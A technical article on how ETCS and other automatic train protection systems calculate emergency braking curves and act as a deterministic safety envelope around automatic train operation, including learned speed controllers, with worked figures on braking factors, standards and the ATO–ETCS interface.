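# Automatic train protection as a safety envelope around learned speed controllers

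## Driving and protecting a train as two separate jobs

Automatic train protection (ATP) supervises a train's speed and position and applies the brakes when the train is about to go too fast or too far. Automatic train operation (ATO) drives the train, setting traction and braking so that it keeps to its timetable and stops at the right spot along the platform. Engineers build modern ATP to a very high safety standard that they don't usually apply to ATO. Because of this split, a railway can in principle replace the driving program with one that learned by practice and leave the protection system unchanged.

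### Stopping distance and sight

Dobell, in *Sanding system slashes braking distance from 1,200m to less than 400m*, puts the total contact area between an eight-wheel railway carriage and its rails at about 8 square centimetres. Both surfaces are smooth steel, so the carriage rolls easily but grips badly. British trains can brake at up to 1.3 m/s², compared with up to 10 m/s² for a car, and timetable planners assume only 0.6 m/s².

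A vehicle that slows from speed v at a constant rate a needs a distance of v²/2a to stop. At 160 km/h that gives about 100 metres for the car, 760 for the train braking as hard as it can, and 1,650 for the train at the timetable rate. These figures assume good grip between wheel and rail, which railway engineers call adhesion and which varies with the weather and the season. Leaves, rust, oil or damp can lower the coefficient of friction to 0.01, and then no brake acting through the wheels can slow a train by more than about 0.1 m/s². A train travelling at 160 km/h on level track would then need about ten kilometres to stop. Dobell describes a milder case, in which a test train on deliberately slippery track took 1,200 metres to stop from 88 km/h, and less than 400 with a new system that applies sand between wheel and rail.

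Railways plan for even longer stopping distances because they add reaction time and safety margins. *Introduction to ETCS Braking Curves* (2020), from the European Union Agency for Railways (ERA), gives worked examples for a downhill slope of 1 in 100, measured from the first prompt to the driver until the train stops. A high-speed train at 300 km/h needs 7,513 metres, a three-coach passenger train at 160 km/h needs 2,107 metres, and a 600-metre freight train at only 100 km/h needs 2,189 metres.

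A train driver cannot see an obstacle two kilometres away round a curve. Coenraad (2023), in *An Introduction to Intermittent and Continuous ATP*, contrasts the railway with the road, where motorists steer their own cars. On a railway, the track steers the train and the signals determine where it has to stop. Trains sometimes run on sight, for instance when another train may be standing on the track ahead, but only slowly. With 200 metres of clear view and braking at 0.6 m/s², the highest safe speed is about 56 km/h, even for a driver with no reaction time.

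### Permissions, limits and brakes

A movement authority is permission, granted in advance, for a train to run as far as a stated point on the track. Traditional signalling divides the line into blocks and normally admits one train at a time to each, so an authority ends at or before the start of the next block that is not free.

A speed restriction is the maximum speed allowed on a stretch of line. ERA's *ERTMS/ETCS Glossary of Terms and Abbreviations* (2023) lists the usual causes of fixed restrictions as the line's general maximum, curves, tunnels, bridges and points (the movable rails where routes join or divide). Temporary restrictions are added to these, and where several overlap, the lowest applies. The restrictions and the end of the authority together determine the maximum permitted speed for every metre of the route, which falls to zero where the authority ends.

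Drivers sometimes make mistakes, and automatic train protection (ATP) exists because of the resulting accidents. Coenraad traces ATP to the train stop, a trackside device, at first mechanical and later magnetic, that braked any train passing a red signal. Engineers mostly could not make train stops fail-safe, but they accepted this because the driver and the device were independent. An accident required both to fail at once, so the probabilities multiply. To use invented figures, if a driver wrongly passes one red signal in 10,000 and the device fails one time in 1,000, both fail together once in ten million. This calculation holds only if nothing causes both to fail together. Later systems checked the train's speed some distance before the red signal, and modern ones supervise it the whole way.

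Drivers and ATO use the service brake, which is adjustable, in normal running. The emergency brake applies a predefined force in the shortest possible time, to stop the train with a known level of performance. ATP can command the emergency brake, and in some installations it commands the full service brake first, to spare the train and the track. Either command counts as an intervention. ERA's *Braking curves* opens with the point that the protection system has no brakes of its own. It predicts how the train will slow and sends a command, but the train will stop as predicted only if its own braking system performs as the prediction assumed.

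### ETCS and its counterparts

The European Train Control System (ETCS) is the standard European protection system, and its specifications are public. Transponders on the track, called balises, or a radio link send the movement authority to the train. An on-board computer then works out the limits and supervises the run.

Many metros use communications-based train control. IEEE (2025), the engineering association that sets the standard for it, defines it by precise train location, a continuous two-way data link, and processors that carry out ATP functions and, optionally, ATO. The United States has positive train control, whose purposes include preventing collisions between trains and derailments from overspeed, according to the Federal Railroad Administration's *Positive Train Control (PTC)*. By 2020 it covered 57,536 route-miles, according to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's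 *Positive train control system* (2026). China has the Chinese Train Control System, whose version for the fastest lines closely resembles the radio-based form of ETCS.

### Who drives and who protects

Railways use four grades of automation (GoA) to describe how work is divided between staff and machines. The table follows the definitions in ERA's *ERTMS/ATO System Requirements Specification* (2023) and lists the protecting role separately.

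| Grade | Who or what drives | What enforces speed and distance limits | Who on board can deal with the unexpected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoA1 | Driver | ATP | Driver |
| GoA2 | ATO, once the driver has started it | ATP | Driver, who stays in the cab and checks that the track ahead is clear |
| GoA3 | ATO, including departure | ATP | Attendant, who can take control in an emergency |
| GoA4 | ATO | ATP | Nobody competent to operate the train |

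The third column is the same for every grade. The last column shows what the railway gives up from one grade to the next, and that loss is easy to underrate. A driver at GoA2 can brake for a person on the line, or because the train is behaving oddly, and neither has to involve a speed or distance limit. Without a driver, something else has to cover such cases, for example platform doors and fences that keep people off the track, or sensors that detect obstacles. In Coenraad's view, ATP has to take full responsibility for the safe movement of the train in driverless systems.

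Metros reached GoA4 first, helped by closed-off lines and uniform trains. Railway Pro's *Study*, a news report on research by the transport operator RATP Dev, counts more than 2,300 km of such lines in operation worldwide. Main lines are well behind. ERA's ATO specification covers GoA2 and excludes the two higher grades. But Claij (2026), in *Siemens toont haalbaarheid van volledig autonome trein*, reports that Siemens Mobility, Deutsche Bahn and their partners have shown that GoA4 is technically possible on ordinary railway infrastructure.

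People outside the industry tend to confuse driving a train with protecting it, and sometimes the industry does too. After a 2009 collision on the Washington Metro's Red Line killed nine people, Metro switched off automatic driving, and restored it on the Red Line only in 2024 and on the other lines in 2025. But the failure was in train protection. Fortune's *'The transit world is where innovation goes to die'* (2026) recounts that federal investigators blamed a maintenance problem in the signalling that keeps trains apart, and the head of the transit authority says the fault had nothing to do with automatic driving.

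### What a learned controller is

Railways had to decide how far to trust the driver long before learned controllers existed. Coenraad describes two approaches. The French TVM system has a safety-rated cab display and treats the driver as fail-safe, so it places fewer technical demands on the equipment that supervises speed. In the Dutch ATB and German LZB systems, the speed supervision is safety-rated but the cab display is not. If a faulty display misleads the driver, the supervision still brakes the train. A learned controller fits naturally into the Dutch and German approach because safety there does not depend on the driver.

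A speed controller takes in a few measurements, such as speed, position, gradient and time left, and outputs a traction or braking command. Engineers write the rules for choosing that command in a conventional controller, while a learned controller gets its behaviour from training, usually by reinforcement learning. A training program runs the controller many times, normally in simulation, and adjusts it to improve its score.

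A reviewer can check a simple braking rule, such as "brake if v²/2a plus a safety margin exceeds the distance left", where v is the train's speed and a is its braking deceleration. She can ask where the value of a came from and whether the margin is big enough. She can also show with school algebra that a faster train always brakes earlier, on every line.

A small neural network, the most common form of learned controller, might have five inputs, two layers of 64 units and one output, which gives it about 4,600 adjustable numbers. The code that multiplies and adds these numbers fits on a page, and the reviewer can check it like any other code. But this check can't show whether the controller is excellent or terrible, because the code is the same either way and the numbers determine all the behaviour. No single number represents a rule such as "brake earlier when going downhill". Engineers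 can test what the network does, and for small networks they can prove certain things about its outputs, but tests only cover the situations that somebody thought of trying.

### One run between two stations

In this example, which uses illustrative figures, a suburban train running under ETCS at GoA2 has three kilometres of level track to its next stop. The speed limit is 100 km/h, and the movement authority ends 300 metres beyond the stopping mark. The driver checks that the passengers have finished boarding and that nothing is in the way, then starts the ATO, which here contains a learned controller.

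The controller applies traction for about half a minute, until the train reaches 90 km/h about 390 metres from the start. It then cuts the power, and the train coasts for 2.2 kilometres, using no traction energy and losing only 10 km/h to rolling and air resistance. For the last 410 metres the controller applies the service brake at 0.6 m/s². The run takes about two minutes and forty seconds, so a controller that picks traction, coasting or braking once a second makes around 160 choices.

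Meanwhile, the ETCS computer separately calculates, several times a second, how much distance the train would need to stop if the emergency brake command went out now. The calculation uses the measured speed and allows for error in it. The computer then compares the stopping distance with the distance left to the end of the authority, and the speed with the limit. On this run it makes several hundred such comparisons and the train is within both limits every time, so ETCS sends no brake command, as should happen on almost every run.

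Suppose instead that the controller fails when it should start braking and keeps coasting, and that the driver doesn't react either. The train is doing 80 km/h where the limit is 100, so ETCS does not intervene. Even when the train is too close to the platform to stop at the mark, ETCS does not intervene, because the train's authority extends beyond the station. It intervenes only when the distance left to the end of that authority has shrunk to what the emergency brake needs. Provided the brakes perform as predicted, the train stops before the end of its authority. It has probably overshot the platform, but it has not entered track that might be assigned to another train.

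ETCS would have made the same calculation and issued the same brake command whether the controller kept coasting because of a broken sensor, a gradient missing from the training runs, or a flaw in the network that no test had revealed. The main attraction of putting a deterministic protection system around a learned controller is that nobody has to list the ways the controller can go wrong.

The arrangement works in this example because the failure brought the train to a limit that ETCS enforces. If the controller had instead stopped the train in a tunnel and left it there, ETCS would not have intervened, because the train would have been at zero speed with its movement authority intact. The central question about the arrangement is therefore what it guarantees when the controller fails in a way that nobody foresaw.

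## How the protection system decides when to brake

The guarantee in the suburban example depends on one number, the distance that ETCS calculates for an emergency stop. If ETCS underestimates this distance, the train runs past the end of its authority even with the brakes fully on. An overestimate makes every train brake early, so fewer trains fit on the line.

### The inputs

ERA sorts the inputs to the braking calculation into four groups. The on-board equipment measures the train's position, speed and acceleration. The trackside equipment sends the places where the train must stop or slow down, the slopes ahead, and the national values, which are numbers the infrastructure manager (the organisation that runs the track) uses to adjust the calculation. The train operator supplies data about the train, mostly about its brakes, before departure. Everything else, such as the time a driver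 gets to react, comes from the ETCS specification and is the same in every country.

The calculation allows for the worst-case measurement error. The train measures distance from the last balise it used as a reference, so the possible error in its position grows until it passes the next one. In the handbook for its braking-curve calculator, ERA (2024) gives the standard allowance as 5 metres plus 5% of the distance travelled. A kilometre past the balise, the front of the train could be 55 metres ahead of its estimated position, so ETCS has to brake 55 metres earlier.

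### Working back from the target

The system calculates the emergency brake deceleration (EBD) curve backwards from a target, the place where the train must have stopped or slowed down. For every point before the target, the curve gives the highest speed from which the emergency brake, already at full force, would still slow the train in time. For a stop, the infrastructure manager can leave a buffer by placing the target beyond the end of the movement authority.

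At a constant deceleration A, the speed on the curve at a distance d before a stop is √(2Ad). But brakes perform differently at different speeds, and slopes change along the line. ETCS therefore adds two step functions:

A_safe(v, d) = A_brake_safe(v) + A_gradient(d)

A_brake_safe is the deceleration assumed from the emergency brake at speed v. A_gradient is the effect of the slope at location d, and it is negative downhill. A downhill slope of 10‰ (ten metres per kilometre) reduces the deceleration by 9.81 × 0.01, or about 0.098 m/s². Wherever both terms are constant, the curve is a parabola, and the computer joins these arcs end to end.

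Suppose the protection system assumes an emergency brake deceleration of 0.868 m/s² at all speeds, the last 500 metres before the stop are level, and the line before them falls at 10‰. Traced back from the stop, the braking curve rises over the level part to √(2 × 0.868 × 500), which is 29.5 m/s or 106 km/h. Further back, the slope reduces the deceleration to 0.770 m/s², and the curve takes another 719 metres to reach 160 km/h. A train at that speed would therefore need 1,219 metres to stop, compared with 1,138 on a level approach and 1,283 on one that was downhill all the way.

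When a long train is on several slopes at once, ETCS applies the worst of them to the whole train. This is safe but can greatly overestimate the braking distance of a 600-metre freight train crossing a short dip. Marek and Bartholomeus (2024), in *How can ETCS braking curves be adapted to a more realistic behaviour*, list this rule among the points that could still be improved.

### From nominal to guaranteed braking

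Most of the safety margin is inside A_brake_safe. For a train whose brake data the operator has worked out in advance, the formula is:

A_brake_safe = A_brake_emergency × Kdry × [Kwet + M_NVAVADH × (1 − Kwet)]

A_brake_emergency is the nominal deceleration, which the train achieves when all its brakes work as designed. ERA notes that some countries tend to hide a margin in this figure already. The ETCS specification therefore fixes the conditions under which operators establish it, including weather, wheel wear and brake condition, so that nobody counts the same margin twice.

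Kdry allows for the brakes performing worse than nominal on dry rails because pads vary, cylinders lose pressure or a component fails. At a confidence level of 99.9999999%, the train should fail to reach the nominal deceleration multiplied by Kdry in only one emergency braking out of a billion.

The factor Kwet accounts for the loss of braking on wet rails. It comes from track tests because nobody has a good statistical model of how wheels grip a wet rail. Trains have wheel-slide protection, which releases and reapplies the brakes when wheels start to lock, much as anti-lock brakes do on a car. The European standard EN 15595 prescribes tests of this equipment at a reference level of reduced adhesion, and Kwet is the share of dry-rail braking performance that remains. The tests don't cover rails more slippery than the reference, where a train can run past the predicted stopping point.

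M_NVAVADH is a weighting between 0 and 1. At 0, the full wet-rail reduction in braking applies, and at 1, none of it does. An infrastructure manager can raise the weighting where the rails grip better than in the reference tests.

For an illustrative train, take a nominal 1.2 m/s², a Kdry of 0.81, a Kwet of 0.893, a weighting of 0 and a downhill slope of 10‰, all constant. Then:

1.2 × 0.81 × 0.893 − 0.098 ≈ 0.77 m/s²

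At the nominal braking rate on level track, the train would stop from 160 km/h in 823 metres. At 0.77 m/s², it needs about 1,283 metres. The dry-rail factor accounts for 193 metres of the difference, the wet-rail factor for 122 and the slope for 145. These figures don't include the distance travelled while the brakes come on.

The formula also divides responsibility between two organisations that European law keeps separate. The train operator is responsible for the nominal deceleration, Kwet, and a table with a value of Kdry at each confidence level. The infrastructure manager chooses the confidence level and the weighting, and sends both to the train as national values. In the example, changing the weighting from 0 to 1 would shorten the distance by about 150 metres with no change to the train. ERA's handbook gives the most cautious settings as defaults, with a weighting of 0 and a confidence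 level of 99.9999999%.

### Where the dry-rail factor comes from

ERA's introduction to the curves mentions Monte Carlo simulation (repeated random trials on a computer) only as an example of how to find Kdry. A standard for this, EN 17997:2025, has existed since January 2025, and iTeh Standards' *Railway applications* reproduces part of it. The standard sets out how to derive the brake data of trains with a known composition and requires engineers to document the steps and validate the software they use.

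Engineers first list everything on the train that produces braking force and how much each brake unit contributes. They then look for other parts whose failure would reduce that force, which can include the power supply, the vehicle control system and the motors. A motor that keeps pulling after the brake command cancels some of the braking.

The simulation runs many trials. In each one, it randomly varies friction and cylinder pressure around their normal values and selects failed parts at random according to set probabilities. It then divides the total remaining braking force by the nominal force. Kdry at a given confidence level is the ratio that all but the permitted fraction of trials reach. At the strictest level that fraction is one in a billion, so simple counting would need several billion trials. An annex to the standard covers how the number of trials affects the result.

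Kdry depends heavily on the number of independent brake units. As an invented example, suppose each unit either works fully or fails completely, and fails once in 10,000 brakings. A train with two such units loses both once in 100 million brakings, which is too often for the strictest level, so its Kdry at that level is zero. A train with ten units loses three or more only about once in eight billion brakings, so its Kdry is 0.8.

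Real brake data show the same pattern. Manlik (2025), in *Parameter des Gamma-Bremsmodell für die MIREO R 3 Teiler*, gives Siemens's calculated values for a three-car regional train that can run alone or with up to three others coupled to it. These are the values of Kdry between 100 and 120 km/h:

| Accepted shortfalls | One unit | Two units | Three units | Four units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
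| 1 in 100,000 | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.93 |

The nominal deceleration is almost the same for one unit (1.24 m/s²) as for four (1.22 m/s²), and the wet-rail correction factor, Kwet, is 0.8 throughout. With these values held constant on level track, ETCS would allow a single unit 966 metres to stop from 120 km/h, and four coupled units 612 metres. Under normal conditions, both would stop in about 450 metres. ETCS allows the single unit more distance because one fault can disable a larger share of its brakes.

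No railway can observe a billion emergency brakings, so the one-in-a-billion figure is only as reliable as the failure rates and distributions that go into the model, including their extremes, where data are thinnest. EN 17997 also limits the model to random failures and deviations, so engineers have to exclude design mistakes and software faults by other means, such as design reviews. A wrongly designed valve fitted to every car, for example, would break the assumption that failures in different cars are independent, on which the good values for long trains depend.

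ERA also warns against the common mistake of mistaking the 10⁻⁹ associated with Kdry for the 10⁻⁹ in the safety target for the on-board ETCS equipment. That target is a tolerable hazard rate per hour and covers only failures to command the brakes when required, whereas Kdry concerns what the brakes do after the command arrives.

### From the curve to the brake command

The EBD curve describes a train whose emergency brake is already at full force, but a real brake takes a few seconds to build up. ETCS therefore has to send the brake command earlier, at the emergency brake intervention (EBI) limit, so that the train is on or below the curve when the brake reaches full force.

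ETCS makes pessimistic assumptions about those seconds. It adds the largest possible measurement error to the speed. If the train is accelerating at the time of the calculation, ETCS projects that it will keep accelerating while the brakes build up, but if the train is slowing down, ETCS holds the speed constant. *ETCS Braking curves*, by the Czech signalling company AŽD, explains that this asymmetry can lead to needless interventions on trains that are already braking hard enough.

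ERA's example of a three-coach train has a brake build-up time of 3.5 seconds and a speed error of 2.98%. With these figures, the illustrative train might actually be travelling at 165 km/h when its measured speed is 160 km/h. It would cover 160 metres while the brakes built up and another 1,360 metres while they slowed it, so the EBI limit is about 1,520 metres before the target. If the train were accelerating at 0.3 m/s², the limit would be about 65 metres further from the target. A controller that keeps the power on near the limit therefore triggers the intervention earlier.

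The other limits come earlier and give the driver a chance to avoid the emergency brake. The distances in the table are for the same train at 160 km/h, without the optional service brake limit.

| Limit | What happens when the train reaches it | Distance to target |
|---|---|---|
| Indication | The display prompts the driver to start braking | 2,100 m |
| Permitted speed | The train is now too fast, and the display shows this prominently | 1,700 m |
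| Warning | A further warning sounds | Between permitted speed and intervention |
| Service brake intervention (SBI), optional | ETCS commands the full service brake | Before EBI, by the service brake's build-up time |
| Emergency brake intervention (EBI) | ETCS commands the emergency brake | 1,520 m |

The driver has nine seconds between the indication and the permitted-speed limit, then four more before ETCS intervenes. If the train has a service brake intervention (SBI) limit, the four seconds end at that limit, so the indication and permitted-speed limits come earlier.

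The computer keeps recalculating where these limits lie for the train's current speed, and they move towards the target as the train slows. ERA points out that ETCS never calculates a whole braking curve, although drivers tend to think of the falling permitted speed on their display as one.

Only the EBD curve and the EBI limit belong to what ERA calls the parachute. The driver's thirteen seconds are for comfort and good driving, and removing them would not move the EBI limit. Engineers also calculate service brake performance without worst-case factors, because EN 17997 treats it as not relevant to safety.

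### What the margins add up to

In ERA's high-speed example, the train travels 7,513 metres between the indication and the stop. Braking at the nominal rate accounts for only 3,212 of those metres, and the thirteen seconds allowed for the driver account for another 1,083.

ERA does the calculation for the three-coach train twice, both times from 160 km/h on a 10‰ downhill slope. In one calculation the computer uses brake data prepared specifically for that train, and in the other it uses a single percentage, entered by hand, that describes the train's braking power.

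| Part of the distance | Prepared brake data | Single percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Driver's time, indication to permitted speed | 400 m | 400 m |
| Driver's time, permitted speed to EBI | 178 m | 178 m |
| Speed measurement error | 81 m | 127 m |
| Brake build-up | 156 m | 223 m |
| Slope | 144 m | 203 m |
| Correction factors | 387 m | 412 m |
| Braking at the nominal rate | 760 m | 921 m |
| Total | 2,107 m | 2,464 m |

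The train and its brakes are the same in both columns, but in the second calculation the driver must start braking 357 metres earlier. The train covers that distance in eight seconds at 160 km/h, which directly increases the gap the next train must keep.

### Trains of variable composition

Trains with one fixed composition, or a few known ones, can carry prepared brake data, and ETCS engineers call them gamma trains. A freight train may have different wagons every day, so nobody can run the simulation for it in advance. For trains like this, called lambda trains, the driver or the person preparing the train enters the braked weight percentage, which is the sum of the vehicles' braked weights divided by the total weight. Braked weight is a rating of braking power in tonnes and can exceed a vehicle's actual weight. The three-coach train has a braked weight percentage of 143.

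A standard algorithm converts the percentage into a deceleration and a build-up time. ERA describes the results as mathematical artefacts without physical meaning, although the algorithm as a whole agrees with braking distances measured in extensive field tests. It is valid up to 200 km/h, for percentages from 30 to 250, and for passenger trains of up to 900 metres and freight trains of up to 1,500. ETCS then applies correction factors from the infrastructure manager:

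A_brake_tuned = A_brake_converted × Kv_int × Kr_int

Kv_int depends on speed and the type of train, and Kr_int depends on the train's length. A_brake_tuned replaces A_brake_safe in the EBD calculation. A third factor lengthens the build-up time. This matters for freight because air has to travel along a pipe through the whole train. In ERA's example, a 600-metre freight train with slow-acting brakes covers 421 metres at 100 km/h before the brakes take full effect.

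This formula has no confidence level. The percentage doesn't reflect how many independent brake units a train has, how much their performance varies, or how well they work on wet rails. Two trains of the same type and length with the same percentage get the same curve, even if one is far more likely to brake less strongly than the curve assumes. ERA states that the reliability of such curves is unquantified and may vary between train types. It adds that infrastructure managers use the factors to make ETCS fit their older signalling, and that the railways could not agree on default values.

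For a gamma train, an engineer can use the model to estimate how often the emergency brake should fall short on dry rails. For a lambda train, the engineer has no such estimate and must rely on the experience that went into the national factors. The protection system is deterministic in both cases, so a learned controller on a freight locomotive would get the same prompt brake command as one on a passenger unit, but engineers would know less about how well the freight train would then brake.

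### What changed in Baseline 4

The ETCS specifications come in numbered releases called baselines. Baseline 2 had no common algorithm for braking curves, so computers from different suppliers produced different braking distances for the same type of train. Railways and manufacturers needed more than ten years of discussion to agree on the harmonised calculation, which arrived with Baseline 3. EN 17997 refers to that baseline.

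Baseline 4, part of European law since 2023, keeps the structure of the calculation but removes one of its cruder assumptions (Marek, 2024, *ETCS Braking curves*). Baseline 3 uses the same brake build-up time whether a train needs to stop or only to slow down a little. Under Baseline 4, the computer calculates the time separately for each target, based on how much the train needs to slow down.

The difference is largest for trains with slow brakes. An illustrative freight train whose deceleration rises steadily to 0.6 m/s² over 30 seconds needs about 17 seconds and 309 metres to slow from 70 to 60 km/h, so it reaches the lower speed before its brakes reach full force. The old method, which uses a fixed build-up time, assumes the train continues at 70 km/h for 15 seconds and then brakes at full force, which takes 375 metres. It therefore makes the train brake 66 metres too early for this small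 reduction in speed.

Marek reports that the developers checked the new method against more than 4,000 braking measurements and that Dutch drivers tried it in a simulator. One benefit he lists is that drivers can follow the permitted speed more closely and need not drop below the target speed. A controller trained to save time and energy should also benefit from this.

The protection system still treats a train that is already braking as if its speed were constant. According to Marek, a proposal to change this is pending, and a solution may come in 2027. Marek and Bartholomeus say the adhesion model could also still be improved.

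Not every train on Baseline 4 will use the new calculation. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/693* (2026) describes a complete version of the specifications and two reduced ones, and Marek says the new build-up time applies to equipment that implements the complete version. Trains on the same line will therefore have different limits for years, and a controller trained with one version of the calculation may run under another in service.

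### The metro equivalent

Metros with communications-based train control use a similar calculation, usually called a safe braking model. It assumes the train is moving faster than measured and may still be accelerating because of a fault. It allows time for the equipment to react, cut traction and build up the emergency brake, then assumes the train brakes at a guaranteed emergency rate until it stops. Metros often run one type of train on a line, with one organisation responsible for both train and track, so they can agree on a single rate and have less need to divide responsibility as the ETCS formula does. Separate standards cover the brakes themselves. iTeh Standards' *Railway applications* (2023) summarises a European draft for urban rail, which includes criteria for adhesion and stopping distance and the performance a train must keep after a single brake failure.

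## How the speed controller is connected to the protection system

ETCS calculates its emergency brake intervention (EBI) limit whether a driver or ATO is driving. When ATO drives, ETCS also sends it the inputs to that calculation several times a second, so that ATO can run the train close to the limit without reaching it. ATO sends very little information back to ETCS, and the safety of the arrangement depends heavily on that.

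### Who may command what

SUBSET-125, ERA's specification for ATO over ETCS, describes ATO as a set of non-safety functions. *ERTMS/ATO Operational Requirements* (2023), from the ERTMS Users Group, an association of European railways, adds that another system, such as ETCS, must provide any safety function that automatic driving needs. The group's *ERTMS/ATO Operational Principles* (2023) allows ATO to drive only where ETCS is protecting the train.

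ATO controls traction and the service brake but may not command the emergency brake. A brake command from the driver or an on-board safety system takes precedence over ATO's commands, and ATO must be unable to apply traction while the emergency brake is on. ERA lists these last two rules as exported constraints, which bind whoever installs ATO in the train. The installer should be responsible for them if the software is a neural network, because if ATO itself had to cut the power when ETCS braked, the rule would be only as reliable as the network. An interlock in the train's wiring, for example, cuts the power even if the network keeps commanding full traction.

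The driver can take over from ATO by moving the lever to a brake position or by switching ATO off on the cab display. Moving the lever to a traction position sounds a warning but has no effect on the train. The driver, ATO and the safety systems can each slow the train, but only ATO can apply traction while it is driving.

ATO also disengages when ETCS commands the emergency brake or the full service brake. Once ETCS has stopped braking, the movement authority allows the train to move, and the doors are closed, the driver has to select ATO again to restart it. A controller that has driven the train to the limit therefore can't do so again until the driver re-engages it.

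If ATO finds an inconsistency in its timetable or track data that affects the next stretch, it keeps to its last speed profile for five seconds without applying traction. It then applies the full service brake unless the driver has taken over. If ATO fails outright, it sends no traction or brake commands, and the driver continues manually under ETCS protection. A badly trained network would trigger neither response, because its wrong traction commands would still arrive on time and in the correct format.

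### The data link

ERA's *ERTMS/ATO ATO-OB / ETCS-OB FFFIS Application Layer* (2023), also known as SUBSET-130, lists every message that the two on-board systems exchange.

| Direction | Interval | Content |
|---|---|---|
| ETCS to ATO | 200 ms | Position, speed and acceleration; the nearest EBI limit; slopes, speed restrictions and the end of the authority; brake delays |
| ETCS to ATO | 200 ms | Safe emergency brake decelerations |
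| ETCS to ATO | 1 s | Train data, such as length, maximum speed and braked weight percentage |
| ETCS to ATO | 100–200 ms | The driver's selections on the cab display |
| ATO to ETCS | 100 ms | Request for automatic driving mode |
| ATO to ETCS | 100 ms | Information for the cab display |
| Both ways | When needed | Messages for entering and viewing ATO data |

At 160 km/h the train covers about 9 metres in 200 milliseconds. ETCS therefore sends each position with the time at which it determined it, and ATO adds the distance travelled since then. If no new message arrives for one second, during which the train would cover 44 metres, the last message expires.

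The EBI location in the first message applies only to the train's current speed. To plan a whole braking run, ATO also needs the limits for the lower speeds the train will pass through, which it calculates from the decelerations. ETCS sends up to ten values of A_brake_safe for different speed ranges, the effect of up to 50 slopes, and any cap on deceleration for slippery rails. These numbers come from the protection system's own calculation, so ATO doesn't need a separate model of the emergency brake.

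None of ATO's messages contains a speed, position or brake value that ETCS uses to supervise the train. Most carry information for the driver's display, such as the time left at the platform and the name of the next stop. A faulty controller could make that display misleading, but its messages could not change the EBI limit.

Older protection systems give the speed controller less information. *Automatic Train Operation over Legacy Automatic Train Protection Systems* (Buurmans, 2019) studied ATO on a regional line in the Netherlands that uses a national protection system called ATBNG. Trains there must brake when the lineside signals order it, without waiting until ATBNG's own limit forces them to. ATBNG cannot give ATO all the information it needs to follow those orders. The most promising remedies in the thesis take the missing information from the traffic management system, which plans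 and directs trains.

### Driving close to the limit

ATO calculates three speed profiles. One meets the timetable with as little energy as possible, one stops the train accurately at the platform, and one avoids an ETCS intervention. ERA calls the third calculation supervised speed envelope management. Another function turns the three profiles into traction and brake commands.

The highest speed that avoids an intervention depends on what ETCS is supervising. Where no stop or lower speed limit is close ahead, ATO must keep to the permitted speed. On the approach to such a target, it must stay below the EBI limit. Just before the end of an authority, ETCS may supervise a fixed low speed, called the release speed, so that the train can creep up to the end. ATO must not exceed the release speed.

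For the approach to a target, ATO repeats much of the ETCS calculation of the EBI limit, using the values that ETCS sends. The illustrative train from the braking calculation had a safe deceleration of 0.77 m/s², a build-up time of 3.5 seconds and a speed error of 3%. If this train has 800 metres left to its target and is not accelerating, the highest true speed u from which the emergency brake would stop it in time satisfies:

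3.5u + u²/(2 × 0.77) = 800

This gives 32.5 m/s, or 117 km/h. Allowing for measurement error, ATO can run at a measured speed of just under 114 km/h without an intervention. At the same place, a driver would exceed the permitted speed at 104 km/h.

The difference comes from the four seconds that ETCS gives a driver between the permitted-speed limit and the intervention. ATO does not have to notice a display or hear a warning, and it receives the location of the EBI limit five times a second. The ERTMS Users Group therefore lets ATO ignore the permitted, warning and service brake intervention (SBI) curves, which it classes as not relevant to safety, on the approach to a target when the timetable requires the train's full capability. Elsewhere, ATO must still obey the permitted speed because it represents the line's speed restriction.

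The train's brakes can limit how much ATO gains from this freedom. To stay just below the EBI limit while braking from 160 km/h, the illustrative train would have to slow at nearly 0.7 m/s², which is more than the 0.6 m/s² that British timetable planners assume. A controller restricted to 0.6 m/s² would have to start braking before it reached the limit.

ETCS allows for this way of driving through its automatic driving mode, which ATO requests with a single bit. In this mode, ETCS no longer commands the service brake at the SBI limit on the approach to a target, and it silences the overspeed and warning sounds. A system with no safety rating therefore has some influence on the protection system, but the influence is small because the driver has to select ATO before it can drive and the EBI limit stays in force.

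With this change, if the controller brakes too late, the first automatic response is the emergency brake, and the driver hears no overspeed warning beforehand. In a case study of level crossings, Buurmans warns that drivers supervising ATO may be less aware of the situation and react more slowly than those actively driving. Suppliers can compensate by keeping ATO further from the limit, and SUBSET-125 lets them choose the size of that margin.

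### Where a learned controller fits

SUBSET-125 describes the methods for calculating all three speed profiles as "supplier specific". It specifies the inputs and the required behaviour, but not how the software gets from one to the other. A learned controller can therefore replace a conventional one without any change to ETCS.

Engineers already design the speed controller in different ways. Jousselin and Bourhis (2026), in *Yard to station automatic movement model report*, describe a simulated GoA2 system in which one program searches for an energy-saving speed profile and another follows it by predicting the train's motion a short way ahead. Idrovo, Zabalegui and colleagues, in *Driving the future of autonomous train operation*, identify reinforcement learning as an emerging method for choosing a profile and controlling the train, and give examples from metros and high-speed lines.

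A learned controller would still have to meet the functional requirements, including staying short of the EBI limit. A controller that occasionally reached this limit would breach the ATO specification, even though ETCS would intervene each time.

Suppliers don't have to use learning for every step. A conventional program can calculate the highest speed that avoids an intervention, using known formulas and data that ETCS supplies, and cap the network's output accordingly. This would be a simple safety filter, meaning software that corrects a command before ETCS has to act.

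ETCS braking must override ATO traction commands, whatever software drives the train. Installers can test this on the finished train by having ATO command full traction while ETCS applies the brakes. If the train's wiring enforces the override, the test result remains valid when the supplier retrains the speed controller.

The hardware and software of the two systems must also be separate enough that a fault in ATO cannot disable ETCS. The European specifications treat them as distinct units with a standard interface between them, and ERA requires that ATO's self-tests have no effect on ETCS. But the ERTMS Users Group allows other architectures that meet the interoperability requirements, so compliance with the interface does not by itself prove separation. A supplier that ran both programs on one computer would have to show that a fault in ATO cannot overwrite memory that ETCS uses or take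 up the processor time ETCS needs to issue a brake command.

ETCS can protect a train without ATO, but ATO relies on ETCS for the train's position, speed and limits, even when the two run on separate computers. If ETCS has the wrong position, ATO will normally drive using the same wrong position.

The third condition is that the track data in ETCS and ATO are consistent. ETCS gets its description of the line from balises or by radio. ATO's own trackside equipment sends it segment profiles, which describe the track, and journey profiles, which contain the route and timetable. ERA makes the infrastructure manager responsible for keeping the two descriptions consistent.

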